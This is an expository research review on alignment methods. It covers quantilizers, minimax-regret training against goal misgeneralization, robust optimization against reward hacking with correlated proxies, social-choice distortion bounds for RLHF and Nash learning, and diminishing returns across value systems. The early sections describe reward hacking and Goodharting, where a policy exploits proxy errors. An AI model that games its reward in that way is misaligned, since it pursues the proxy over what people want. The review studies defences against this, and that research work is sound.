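In the example with tails of 1/t², the average error is 2 but the average squared error is infinite. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 overvalues its choices by at most 20 on average, while the other two limits allow a loss of any size.

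It isn't clear how often real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues used open-source reward models to score 30,000 random strings and 16,000 language model replies, and most of the results looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best string 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of about 13 but gained less than 0.03 in average reward. These were small models from 2023, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings. Capping the reward would remove heavy tails, but a trading system with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid the very largest losses.

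### Training on the situations with the most regret

Other methods specify the adversary's options directly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) lets the adversary choose the training environment. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In the paper's main example, a mouse learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so it may learn to go to the corner instead.

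Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training finds a policy whose average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. If the cheese is outside the corner in only 1% of the training mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so it meets that standard. It may then fail in almost every maze after deployment. Minimax-regret training instead seeks the policy with the lowest regret in its worst maze. Because the mouse sees which maze it is in, a single policy can be optimal in all of them, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. In theory, any policy within 0.01 of that has a regret of at most 0.01 under every mix of mazes, including the training mix.

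The researchers tested this in three maze games, varying the share of training mazes where the two goals conflict, from 0% to 100%. In the corner game, agents given ordinary training learned the right goal only when the share was about 10%. Methods that picked out high-regret mazes for further training succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares. The strongest of these methods, which could edit mazes and was given the exact best return for each one, did well in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

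The practical versions have to estimate regret, and their estimates can be wrong. In a game where the mouse collects keys to open chests, the editing method did worse than ordinary training when it estimated the best return from the mouse's own past attempts. The mouse had rarely earned high returns in the mazes that mattered, so the method underestimated the regret there. None of the standard versions helped when no training maze separated the two goals, because they had no such maze to select.

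This method covers a set of situations under one known reward function, so it doesn't protect against wrong values. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable even in the rare mazes. If the reward were wrong there, the method would train the system more heavily on those mistakes.

### Training against every reward that correlates with the proxy

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) varies the values over a specification set that contains every reward function with a given correlation r with the proxy, measured on the states and actions that a reference policy visits. It rescales all rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy.

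Every reward in the set is then r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times something uncorrelated with the proxy, which the adversary may choose. If P is the policy's average proxy reward, its worst-case value is

r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the policy's visits depart from the reference policy's. It equals the average likelihood ratio C minus 1. Raising the proxy requires a certain amount of departure, and the adversary can exploit only the excess. Suppose r is 0.4 and two policies both have P = 2. The worst case is 0.34 for the policy with χ² = 4.25, which is better than the reference policy, and −1.03 for the one with χ² = 8.

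Liu and colleagues trained policies to maximise this worst case in five settings. They compared these policies with ones trained by an earlier method from Laidlaw and colleagues, which also penalises departures from the reference policy but optimises a single fixed proxy. In the language-model setting, a small reward model served as the proxy and a much larger one stood in for the true reward.

| Setting | True reward, earlier method | True reward, worst-case training | Worst case, earlier method | Worst case, worst-case training |
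|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Blood glucose control | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Worst-case training lowered the true reward by about 25% to 35% in three settings and raised it somewhat in the other two. It improved the worst case in all five, often by a large factor. But every policy in the table still has a worst case below 0, which is the reference policy's worst case on this scale. The best achievable worst case is therefore at least 0, so the training must have ended well below that optimum.

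The method is also sensitive to r, which a developer usually doesn't know. In the traffic environment, the trained policy earned less true reward than the reference policy at seven of the nine values of r that Liu and colleagues tried. The earlier method beat the reference policy at seven of its nine corresponding settings.

If the true correlation is lower than the assumed one, the guarantee weakens. The traffic policy in the table assumes r = 0.3, and its worst case falls from −268 to about −2,800 if r is actually 0.1. The guarantee doesn't cover states that the reference policy never visits, because the correlation isn't measured there. The new traffic policy never entered such states, whereas the earlier method's policy spent about 0.04% of its time in them.

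A second version of the method allows only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. This smaller set makes a positive guarantee possible. In the pandemic setting, the policy's worst case over such rewards was 0.65. When Liu and colleagues added a political feature absent from training, the worst case fell to −0.17.

### Relying less on uncertain scores

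Developers can also estimate which scores are likely to be wrong. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that they gave widely different scores to the same reply. Their method uses the average score as the reward and multiplies the KL penalty for each reply by the variance of its scores. The policy can therefore move more freely towards replies whose scores vary little.

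Banerjee and colleagues use a probability distribution as the specification set. They assume that each true score equals the estimate plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and known variance. For a simplified version of the method, they prove that training with the variances does not increase the chance that the policy ends up worse than the reference policy. In a simulation with three options, training with the variances reduced this chance from 39% to 0.15%.

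To test the full method, they trained 80 policies with it and 80 without it for each pairing of a language model and a source of rewards. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the rewards came from the ten reward models, and a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The method cut the share of policies that did worse than the reference from 29% to 5%. It did not measurably lower the average true reward, which was 0.34 with the method and 0.31 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

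In six other pairings, the share fell by 5 to 29 percentage points, again with no significant change in the average. These tests were easier to pass because the errors were centred on the true score by design. Another language model gave each reply a range of scores, training used random scores from that range, and the researchers defined the true score as the midpoint of the range.

The method helps most when some scores are much less certain than others. It can't detect an error that all the reward models share. If the training data always favour longer replies, ten models trained on them may all overvalue length. Their scores then have low variance, and the policy moves towards long replies with little penalty. Liu and colleagues also tried a group of reward models in their language-model setting, though without the variance-weighted penalty. The resulting policy improved on the reference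 by less than half as much as the policy trained with their own method.

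## Can one model serve people who disagree?

One model can come within a known factor of the best average utility for people who disagree, but some of them may get nothing they want. The model can fall short because people's wishes conflict, and then no single policy suits everyone even if the developer knows exactly what each person wants. It can also fall short because the developer doesn't know this, since people usually report only which of two replies they prefer, not how much they prefer it.

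Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, illustrate conflict between users with an example of two equally common types and two replies. Each type gets a utility of 1 from its favourite reply and 0 from the other. A lottery that gives one reply with probability p has an expected utility of p for one type and 1 − p for the other, so the average is 1/2 whatever p is. Better information therefore can't improve a policy that treats everyone alike, but a policy that can vary its reply by user type can give everyone a utility of 1.

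Researchers measure the loss from missing information by distortion. This is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of a policy learned from comparisons. In the two-type example, every lottery achieves the best possible average, so distortion is 1 and the whole loss comes from conflict.

### Why comparisons hide how much people care

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply the Bradley–Terry formula to each person separately. Each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and prefers reply x to reply y with probability

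σ(β · (u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here β measures how reliably people choose the reply they like better, not the strength of a KL penalty. With β = 10, a person picks a reply with utility 0.1 over one with utility 0 about 73% of the time, and picks a reply with utility 1 over the same alternative 99.995% of the time. The second gap in utility is ten times as large, but the probability is only about twice as far from 50%.

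This can hide the best reply completely. Suppose 32% of people value reply a at 1 and all other replies at 0, while the other 68% value a at 0 and all other replies at 0.1. With β = 10, the majority's weak preference cancels out the minority's strong one, and people split evenly on every pair of replies. Reply a has an average utility of 0.32, against 0.07 for each of the others. But the data look like coin flips whichever reply is in a's position, so no method can use them to find it. With 100 replies, choosing at random gives less than a quarter of reply a's average utility.

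As the majority's preference gets weaker, and the minority shrinks to keep the balance, the best factor that any method can guarantee approaches

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. Gölz and colleagues prove this limit for every method that gets one comparison from each person. With more comparisons per person, it still holds for any method that gives a reply at most an average share of the probability when that reply loses to every other by majority vote.

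| β | Chance of choosing a reply worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible factor | Guaranteed fraction of the best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 0.20 |

The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because the developer can infer how much they care only from how often they choose the reply they like less. That inference depends on everyone having the same β. If some people answer more carefully than others, the model treats them as caring more.

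If people never make such mistakes, distortion grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of replies, even when replies can be chosen by lottery and utilities are on a normalised scale. This is a poor guarantee for language models, which can write an almost unlimited number of replies. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) assumes that utilities are weighted sums of a reply's features and proves bounds that depend on the number of features instead, so adding a duplicate reply does not weaken them.

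### How Nash learning reaches the limit

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, achieves the best possible factor. It treats training as a game between two policies. Each policy writes a reply, a randomly chosen person picks the one they prefer, and a policy's payoff is its chance of winning minus its chance of losing. Because the game is symmetric, an equilibrium policy π wins at least as often as it loses against every rival, including π*, the policy with the highest average utility.

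To turn this into a bound on utility, Gölz and colleagues replace the S-shaped choice curve with straight lines. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ β · (u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.

The curve is steepest where the two utilities are equal. Its slope there is β/4, and its average slope between a gap of 0 and a gap of 1 is βℓ. Now let u be the utility of a reply from π, let v be the utility of a reply from π*, and average over people and replies. The left side is at least 0 because π at least ties with π*. Writing W for average utility, this gives

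0 ≤ W(π)/4 − ℓ · W(π*).

So W(π*)/W(π) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the lower bound. The proof works for any convex set of policies, so it still holds if π and π* must both stay within the same KL divergence of a reference policy. It also holds however the developer chooses pairs for comparison, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing.

### Why ordinary reward models can do worse

The more common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits one reward model to everybody's comparisons and trains the policy to score highly on it. With unlimited data and full flexibility, the reward model ranks replies by their Borda score, the chance that a random person prefers the reply to another drawn from the data. Gölz and colleagues show that if the policy can move freely, the worst-case factor for RLHF is at least about β and at most of order β². Their analysis gives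 the same bounds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

The loss can be much larger if the policy must stay close to a reference policy. The numbers below use their construction with β = 10.

| Reply | Utility for one person in 5,000 | Utility for everyone else | Average utility | Chance of beating c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
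| a | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.022% |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.025% |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0.9998 | – |

Suppose c appears in the comparison data 100,000 times as often as a or b. Then nearly every comparison involving a or b is against c. Both almost always lose, but b loses slightly less often because the few people who like it nearly always pick it. The reward model therefore scores b above a, although a is worth 500 times as much on average.

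This would not matter if the policy could give c, which is better than both. But suppose the reference policy gives a and b about half the time each and almost never gives c. With a KL limit of log 2, training can shift probability freely between a and b but cannot make c noticeably more likely, so RLHF gives b almost every time. NLHF would give a, which 73% of people choose over b. Gölz and colleagues prove that the factor for RLHF can grow exponentially with β in this way. If the developer does not draw the two replies in each pair independently, the factor has no upper bound that depends only on β.

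Haghtalab then worked with Oko, Ulichney and others on a partial defence of RLHF, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the replies in the comparison data and those the reference policy gives. They study a version of RLHF that clips extreme values of the learned rewards. If the comparison data come from the reference policy itself, this version achieves a factor of order β, as NLHF does. With a mismatch, they find a factor of about βB in a representative case, ignoring logarithmic terms. Here B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's probability in the data and its probability under the reference policy.

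In the example, data from the reference policy would be almost entirely comparisons between a and b, and the reward model would learn that most people prefer a. The full loss also requires an extreme mismatch. If the reference policy gave c even once in 10¹⁰⁰ replies, ordinary RLHF would lose a factor of about 7 instead of 500.

So the two papers are compatible. The guarantee for NLHF has an exact constant and holds for almost any comparison data, while the guarantee for RLHF has an unspecified constant and needs clipped rewards and well-matched data. A developer can try to get well-matched data by collecting comparisons of replies from the model about to be trained.

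Both analyses assume that the reward model can give every reply its own score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a reward model limited to scoring replies by a weighted sum of features may rank one reply above another even when everyone prefers the second. They also report that adding near-copies of a reply to the data can change the other replies' scores, even if the reward model is fully flexible.

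### Why a good average is not enough

A policy with the best possible average can still be worthless to most people. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) consider three equally common types of user who want a summary. Type A values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Type B values a long summary at 0, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 4. Type C values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Always writing a long summary achieves the highest possible average, 4/3, but is worth nothing to types B and C.

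| Policy | Average utility | A's fraction of own best | B's fraction | C's fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always long | 1.33 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always medium | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Medium 40%, long 30%, short 30% | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Always writing long summaries gives the highest average but leaves B and C with nothing. The lottery in the last row has the highest guaranteed fraction and gives up only a tenth of the average. DPO favours medium summaries, which win slightly more than half of their comparisons against either alternative but have the lowest average of the three. Shirali and colleagues find a similar pattern in a Pew survey of 5,101 people about buying an electric car, where the answer with the highest Borda score is only the second or third choice of each political group.

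NLHF does not protect minorities either. If 60% of people want one answer and 40% want the opposite, NLHF always gives the majority's answer. This maximises average satisfaction when everyone cares equally, but the other 40% never get the answer they want. Choosing by coin flip would give everyone the answer they want half the time, but would lower the average from 0.6 to 0.5.

Shirali and colleagues nevertheless defend the average as the natural target for a single policy. Comparisons don't fix the zero point of each person's utilities, so they can't establish who is worst off or which policy is best for that person. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of people's utilities avoids this problem. This is a good reason not to derive a max-min policy from comparisons alone, but a developer who can justify a zero point in some other way may still use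 a max-min policy.

Anonymous comparisons aren't enough to learn even the average exactly, as the example with the hidden reply shows. More information from each person helps. Halpern and colleagues compare a reply worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. People split evenly between the two, just as they would if everyone were indifferent. With one comparison per person, these populations look the same, but two per person can be enough to identify how common each type of preference is, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured. The time people take to answer also gives information about how much they care.

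### Policies that know whom they are serving

Some of the conflict disappears if the model can treat people differently. Chatbots with user accounts often have custom instructions or a memory of earlier conversations. Brodkey and colleagues use this information to sort users into groups, which may overlap, and look for a single policy that does well for every group. They compare the policy's average utility in each group with that of the best fixed lottery for that group.

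If the groups did not overlap, a developer could simply run NLHF on each one. But with K overlapping groups there can be up to 2ᴷ combinations of memberships, and most combinations would have too few people to learn from. Their algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), avoids this by learning one lottery per group and combining them:

1. Give each group a lottery over the replies and a weight.
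2. When a user arrives, mix the lotteries of the groups they belong to, with larger shares for groups with larger weights.
3. Ask the user to choose between two replies.
4. In each of the user's groups, shift the lottery towards the winning reply and away from the losing one. Raise the group's weight if its lottery favoured the winner more than the mixture did.
5. After the last user, average the mixtures from all rounds to get the final policy.

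With enough data, no fixed lottery beats this policy by a noticeable margin in any group. The straight-line argument for NLHF then applies within each group, so the policy achieves the same factor of about β/2 for all of them at once. No algorithm can guarantee a better factor in general, because group membership may be unrelated to what people want.

The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. It also depends on how the algorithm picks the pairs of replies to compare. With m replies, the number of comparisons grows with m − 1 if the algorithm draws one reply from its current policy and the other at random, and with m(m − 1)/2 if it draws both at random. For 100 replies, these figures are 99 and 4,950.

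The proven bounds require a lot of data. With four options, six groups and a KL limit of 0.5, about 190,000 comparisons are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that no fixed lottery's chance of winning exceeds its chance of losing by more than 0.1 across the whole population. The same guarantee for a group with a tenth of the users takes about 1.9 million comparisons.

The utility guarantee is much better for groups whose members mostly agree. Let the residual be the gap between what members would get on average from their own favourite replies and what they get from the group's best fixed lottery. Applying the straight-line bound to each person's shortfall from their favourite, instead of to their utility, shows that with enough data the policy's loss is at most

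(1/(4ℓ) − 1) × residual.

With β = 10, the policy falls short of the best fixed lottery by at most four times the residual. If that lottery gives members 0.90 on average and their own favourites would give them 0.92, the residual is 0.02. The policy then gives them at least 0.82, or 91% of what the lottery gives, while the general bound guarantees only 20%. If all members share a favourite that the KL limit allows, the residual is 0 and the distortion approaches 1.

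Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They trained on one comparison per person, simulated from the ratings, and measured utility using the ratings of people held out of training. The six overlapping groups were the whole population and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. A parallel test used ratings by a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen personas. The table gives the distortion in the worst-off group.

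| Policy | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance for every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

GLHF had the lowest distortion in every group. For coffee, NLHF served its worst-off group less well than choosing a coffee at random, because it raised the average across the population while making several groups worse off. GLHF did only slightly better than random choice there, however. The researchers chose the groups after looking at a separate sample and deliberately included some with unusual tastes, so GLHF's advantage over NLHF may be smaller for other groups.

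In the main tests, the simulated people always chose the option they rated higher, so β was infinite and the theory gave no guarantee. With β = 4, the worst-group distortion for coffee was 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF.

A policy's result for each group is an average over the group's members. If the groups are based on age, and a tenth of each age group wants something different from the rest, the policy may do well for every group while giving that tenth nothing.

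### Protecting the group that does worst

An earlier response to disagreement was to train the model for whichever group it serves worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) argues that no single reward model can represent groups with sufficiently different preferences, and that one fitted to pooled comparisons tends to follow the majority. Its method learns a separate reward model for each group and maximises the lowest expected reward across the groups.

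In a small experiment, one group preferred text with positive sentiment and the other preferred concise text. The model trained with this method wrote positive, concise text, which satisfied both groups. This is evidence that a single reward model can overlook a good compromise. It doesn't show how to resolve a real conflict, because a text can be both positive and concise.

The method needs scores that are comparable between groups. It can also neglect large gains for other groups because of one group that no policy could serve well, as maximin does in the short-story example. Brodkey and colleagues raise the same objection to a related method that minimises the largest training loss among the groups. A small group's reward model is also hard to estimate, because the group supplies few comparisons.

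Later work treats protection as a limit on how far to pursue the average. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same features, with weights that vary by person. They describe a model by its impact, which is the average change it makes to each feature compared with choosing at random. A person's gain from the model is then the weighted sum of these changes, using that person's weights.

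The achievable impacts form a convex polytope, much like the visit counts of policies that act over time. A developer can therefore maximise the average gain while capping how much anyone can lose, and a single model can come arbitrarily close to the resulting impact. Some model always satisfies the cap, because choosing at random harms nobody by this measure. But if two people have exactly opposite weights and no harm is allowed, both gain 0, as with a specification and its negation. The developer also needs to know each person's or group's weights, so the method cannot work from anonymous comparisons.

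### The cost of reaching agreement

Another way to handle disagreement is to have people talk until they agree. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies how much communication this takes. It considers N agents, who may be people or AI systems, and M objectives, each of which gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about the state and exchange messages. They agree when, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores are very likely to differ by no more than ε.

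Nayebi proves that in some cases any method of reaching agreement must exchange a number of bits of order

M · N² · log(1/ε).

Doubling the number of objectives doubles the communication required, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. If we leave out the unknown constant, 1,000 people who want to agree on five objectives to within 0.01 would have to exchange about 4 megabytes, and a million people about 4 terabytes. For a class of methods in which each message changes beliefs only gradually, the bound becomes M · N² · (Dν + log(1/ε)), where D is the number of possible states and ν measures how far apart the initial beliefs are. With a million states and ν = 0.1, this bound is about 15,000 times as large. Nayebi also gives an algorithm that always reaches agreement, though the communication it requires includes a term that grows with N⁷.

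Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that developers should agree on a short list of objectives. But the theorem is about how hard it is to bring people's estimates together, and its definition of agreement does not involve a policy. People can agree perfectly on how each outcome scores on each objective even when the objectives conflict. In the two-type example, a fixed lottery still averages only 1/2 even if everyone knows exactly what both types want.

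A policy can also do well without any agreement among the people it serves. If no values are negative, picking a person at random and following their favourite policy gives everyone the earlier 1/K guarantee, with K = N, and takes only N messages. GLHF needs only one bit from each user it learns from and doesn't require those users to agree.

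## Do diminishing returns make rival values easier to satisfy together?

Diminishing returns make rival values much easier to satisfy together when each value system can get most of its possible value from a small share of the resources. They help much less when value grows in proportion to resources. They may not help at all when one side values something that the other considers harmful, or when both want the same indivisible thing.

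### Ten value systems and one resource

Suppose one unit of a resource is divided equally among ten value specifications, each of which scores only what happens with its own share. The table shows the value each one gets as a fraction of its optimum, which is the value it would get from the whole unit.

| Value of a share x | Ten value systems | 1,000 value systems |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.10 | 0.001 |
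| √x | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| x/(x + 0.001) | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The last form reaches half of its upper limit at a share of 0.001 and then flattens out. Value systems like this are satiable, but whether they can all be satisfied together depends on how many there are. If a million of them shared equally, each would get about 0.001 of its optimum.

A lottery that gives the whole unit to one of the ten at random yields each an expected 0.1 of its maximum value, whatever the shape of the curve. Dividing the unit equally does no better if value is linear in resources, but it does better if returns diminish, because the first tenth of the unit is then worth more than any later tenth.

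Here, each value system has its own diminishing returns, and nobody combines the scores. The earlier result on symmetric concave objectives was about a concave rule for combining people's utilities.

### A robot that goes to one extreme

*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) uses the example of a robot to show how much depends on the shape of returns. Goodharting means optimising a proxy so hard that it stops tracking what people care about. The robot can stand on a left, centre or right square, and each turn it stays put or moves one square. One reward function gives 1 for each turn on the left square, and another gives 1 for each turn on the right. The robot assigns a 50.1% probability to the first being correct and 49.9% to the second, and it can never learn which is.

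The robot maximises expected reward by going left and staying there forever. Its guaranteed fraction is 0 because it earns nothing if the second function is correct.

Armstrong argues that this policy is nevertheless reasonable. Someone who cares only about the right square may not know in advance which function the robot will find more probable. If the robot commits to the more probable one, this person has an even chance of getting everything they want. A robot that keeps walking back and forth spends only a quarter of its turns on the right square, because half of them go to crossing the centre. Longer stays reduce the time spent crossing, but they can't raise the right square's share above a half without favouring that side.

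The argument works before anyone knows the probabilities, but it assumes that the robot can't learn more about the true reward. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, notes in a comment on Armstrong's post that if the robot can gather this information, committing to the most likely or the average reward function is almost always worse.

To model diminishing returns, Armstrong supposes that after n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1). The robot's optimal policy now visits both squares infinitely often, for any discount rate and any probability of each function above zero. If the robot splits 1,000 turns evenly between the squares, each function gets about 56% of what it would get if the robot spent all 1,000 on that function's square.

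However, "infinitely often" can be a weak guarantee. These returns diminish so slowly that a turn is still worth 0.07 after a million turns. If the robot is 99% sure of the left square, it should stay there for more than 10⁴² turns before a turn on the right becomes worth more. At any ordinary discount rate, a reward that late is worth almost nothing.

Faster saturation protects the less probable value system much more strongly. Suppose an AI rescales two value systems so that each has a best value of 1, then divides one unit of a resource between them to maximise expected value. The table shows what the less probable value system obtains.

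| Returns | Probability 49.9% | Probability 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 0 |
| Square root | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| x/(x + 0.001) | 0.999 | 0.99 |

This matters because Armstrong expects learning methods to give the true values a low probability. Such methods often favour simple functions, and human values are probably complex. In the last row, even underestimating that probability a hundredfold does little harm. But if the candidates don't include the true values, those values have a probability of zero, and no amount of saturation helps.

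Armstrong thinks people fear extreme optimisation because they know their values aren't linear. For example, a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun doesn't seem as good as one with both. A system that trades friendship for fun at a fixed rate may still choose the universe without fun.

### Squares that serve both functions

An option that has some value under both functions can also stop the robot from going to an extreme. Armstrong adds one square worth 0.7 per turn under the left function and 0.5 under the right, and another with these numbers swapped. The first new square has an expected value of 0.60, compared with 0.50 for the left square, so the robot stays on it and guarantees at least half of the best value. A robot that considered only the most probable function would still go left.

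Options can also make the conflict worse. In another version, one square is worth 1.5 under the left function and −0.1 under the right, and a second square has these values reversed. The robot chooses the first square, for an expected value of 0.70, which is worse under the right function than doing nothing.

Armstrong describes the difference using the shape of the Pareto boundary, the set of results from all Pareto-optimal policies. With linear returns and two value systems, the boundary is a straight line, so a tiny change in probability can move the best policy from one end to the other. With square-root returns, the boundary is a quarter circle, and changing one system's probability from 50.1% to 49.9% only moves its share of the best division from 50.2% to 49.8%.

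### The dispute about scale

Some value systems may be easier to satisfy than others, or may be measured in bigger numbers. Suppose the true reward function has a 90% probability and can yield 1 per turn, while a mistaken one has a 2% probability and can yield 100. Their expected values are 0.9 and 2, so the robot pursues the mistaken one. Armstrong proposes putting all the functions on a common scale. He says that every standard method of doing this introduces small distortions, but that any of them removes the problem entirely.

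In the comments, Armstrong said that normalisation doesn't fit the picture of rounded and flat boundaries, and a reader answered that a change of scale amounts to a change in the robot's beliefs. Both points have some merit. Multiplying a reward function by ten has the same effect on the robot's choice as multiplying the odds it assigns to that function by ten. But this only stretches the boundary, so it changes the probability at which the robot switches from favouring one reward function to favouring the other, without making a flat boundary round. The guaranteed fraction doesn't depend on units, so it avoids this problem.

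William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give reasons to doubt that the distortions are small. In "No Easy Eutopia", part of the *Better Futures* series from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, they compare a cautious plan with a riskier one under three moral views. The cautious plan very probably leads to a good but modest future. The riskier one has a 70% chance of an excellent future and a 10% chance of a terrible one. If every view assigns 0 to extinction and 1 to the best feasible future, the riskier plan comes out far worse than extinction. If the views are instead compared using outcomes on which pairs of them seem to agree, the riskier plan comes out far ahead.

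They also object to setting each view's scale by the best and worst feasible futures. In the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this rule, that discovery would have cut an unbounded view's weight to less than a billionth of what it was, merely because the view now had more to gain.

### Which values are satiable

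"No Easy Eutopia" examines which moral views make an excellent future easy to reach. It assigns 0 to extinction and 1 to the best feasible future, and calls a future "mostly great" if it is worth more than 0.5. A view is easygoing if many likely futures are mostly great by its standards, and fussy if few are.

Linear views are hard to satisfy. The reachable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that fills only the Milky Way achieves about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. Settling every galaxy isn't enough either, because MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the best uses of resources to be far better than nearly all the others. Forethought's *The Saturation View* adds that, on many theories of how to value populations, the best future probably consists almost entirely of copies of a few kinds of being. Two linear views that favour different kinds would then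 conflict over how to use every galaxy.

An upper limit on value doesn't always make a view satiable. If the limit applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains very many alien civilisations, then humanity can add only a small amount to a very large total. Any smooth curve is almost a straight line over such a small range, so doubling humanity's contribution nearly doubles the value it adds. For example, going from 1,000,000 to 1,000,002 raises the square root almost exactly twice as much as going from 1,000,000 to 1,000,001.

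The limit can instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. The result then depends on whether a view subtracts bads from goods before applying the limit or limits each separately. The table assumes that n star systems of good are worth n/(n + 1), that bads count equally in the other direction, and that there are 10²² star systems.

| Future | Linear | Limit on the net total | Separate limits |
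|---|---|---|---|
| One good star system, the rest empty | almost 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All good | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All good except one bad star system | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 90% good, 10% bad | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

If a view limits the value of goods and bads separately, one bad star system in 10²² wipes out half the value of the future. Such a view is easy to satisfy with goods, but even tiny amounts of what it counts as bad greatly reduce the value. A view that limits the net total is easy to satisfy overall, but it oddly implies that if goods and bads each fill millions of galaxies and exactly cancel out, adding 100 good star systems raises the value of the future from 0 to 0.99.

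MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore conclude that only a narrow and rather implausible range of views is easygoing. Beckstead (2013) likewise argues that theories on which additional lives have diminishing value face extreme difficulties. But these arguments are about which moral view is correct, and are less informative about what people actually want. Someone who wants a long, comfortable life among friends may be satiable even if the correct moral theory is linear.

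Another reason for pessimism is that value may depend on several things at once, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If the value of a future is the product of five such factors, a compromise that achieves 90% of each achieves only 59% of the best possible value. With twenty factors, it achieves 12%. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that factors between 0 and 1 cannot represent futures that are worse than nothing, which a compromise also has to avoid.

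A future worth a small fraction of the best one need not be bad. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against assuming that a future worth 1/100,000 of the best is barren. The present world with all its pain removed might be worth no more than that.

### One linear value system among nine satiable ones

If one value system is linear in resources and the others are satiable, all of them can do well. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2021) compare three policies for a future with digital minds that gain far more welfare than humans from the same resources: giving everything to humans, giving everything to the digital minds, and giving the digital minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For a utilitarian who adds up all welfare, the third policy is about 99.99% as good as the second. They suggest that it may also be more than 90%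 as good as the first by ordinary human standards, because future wealth could be enormous.

The 90% figure depends on how quickly human values saturate. With the form x/(x + 0.001), a 0.01% share of resources gives only 9% of the best value. For that share to give 90%, human values would have to be half satisfied by about 0.001% of all resources. *Questions about and Objections to "Sharing the World with Digital Minds"* criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for not spelling out the argument for the 90% figure. It also notes that Bostrom had earlier suggested that people might discover new, resource-intensive ways to reach very high well-being.

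The size of the universe makes the claim more plausible. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest there is a case for giving everybody at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the reachable universe. With 10²² stars, each person would get ten million, but eight billion people together would get less than 0.001% of the total.

The same approach works for the ten value systems if one is linear and the other nine have the form x/(x + 0.001):

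| Division | Linear system's fraction | Each satiable system's fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% each | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 72.4% to the linear one, 3.1% to each other | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| 91% to the linear one, 1% to each other | 0.91 | 0.91 |
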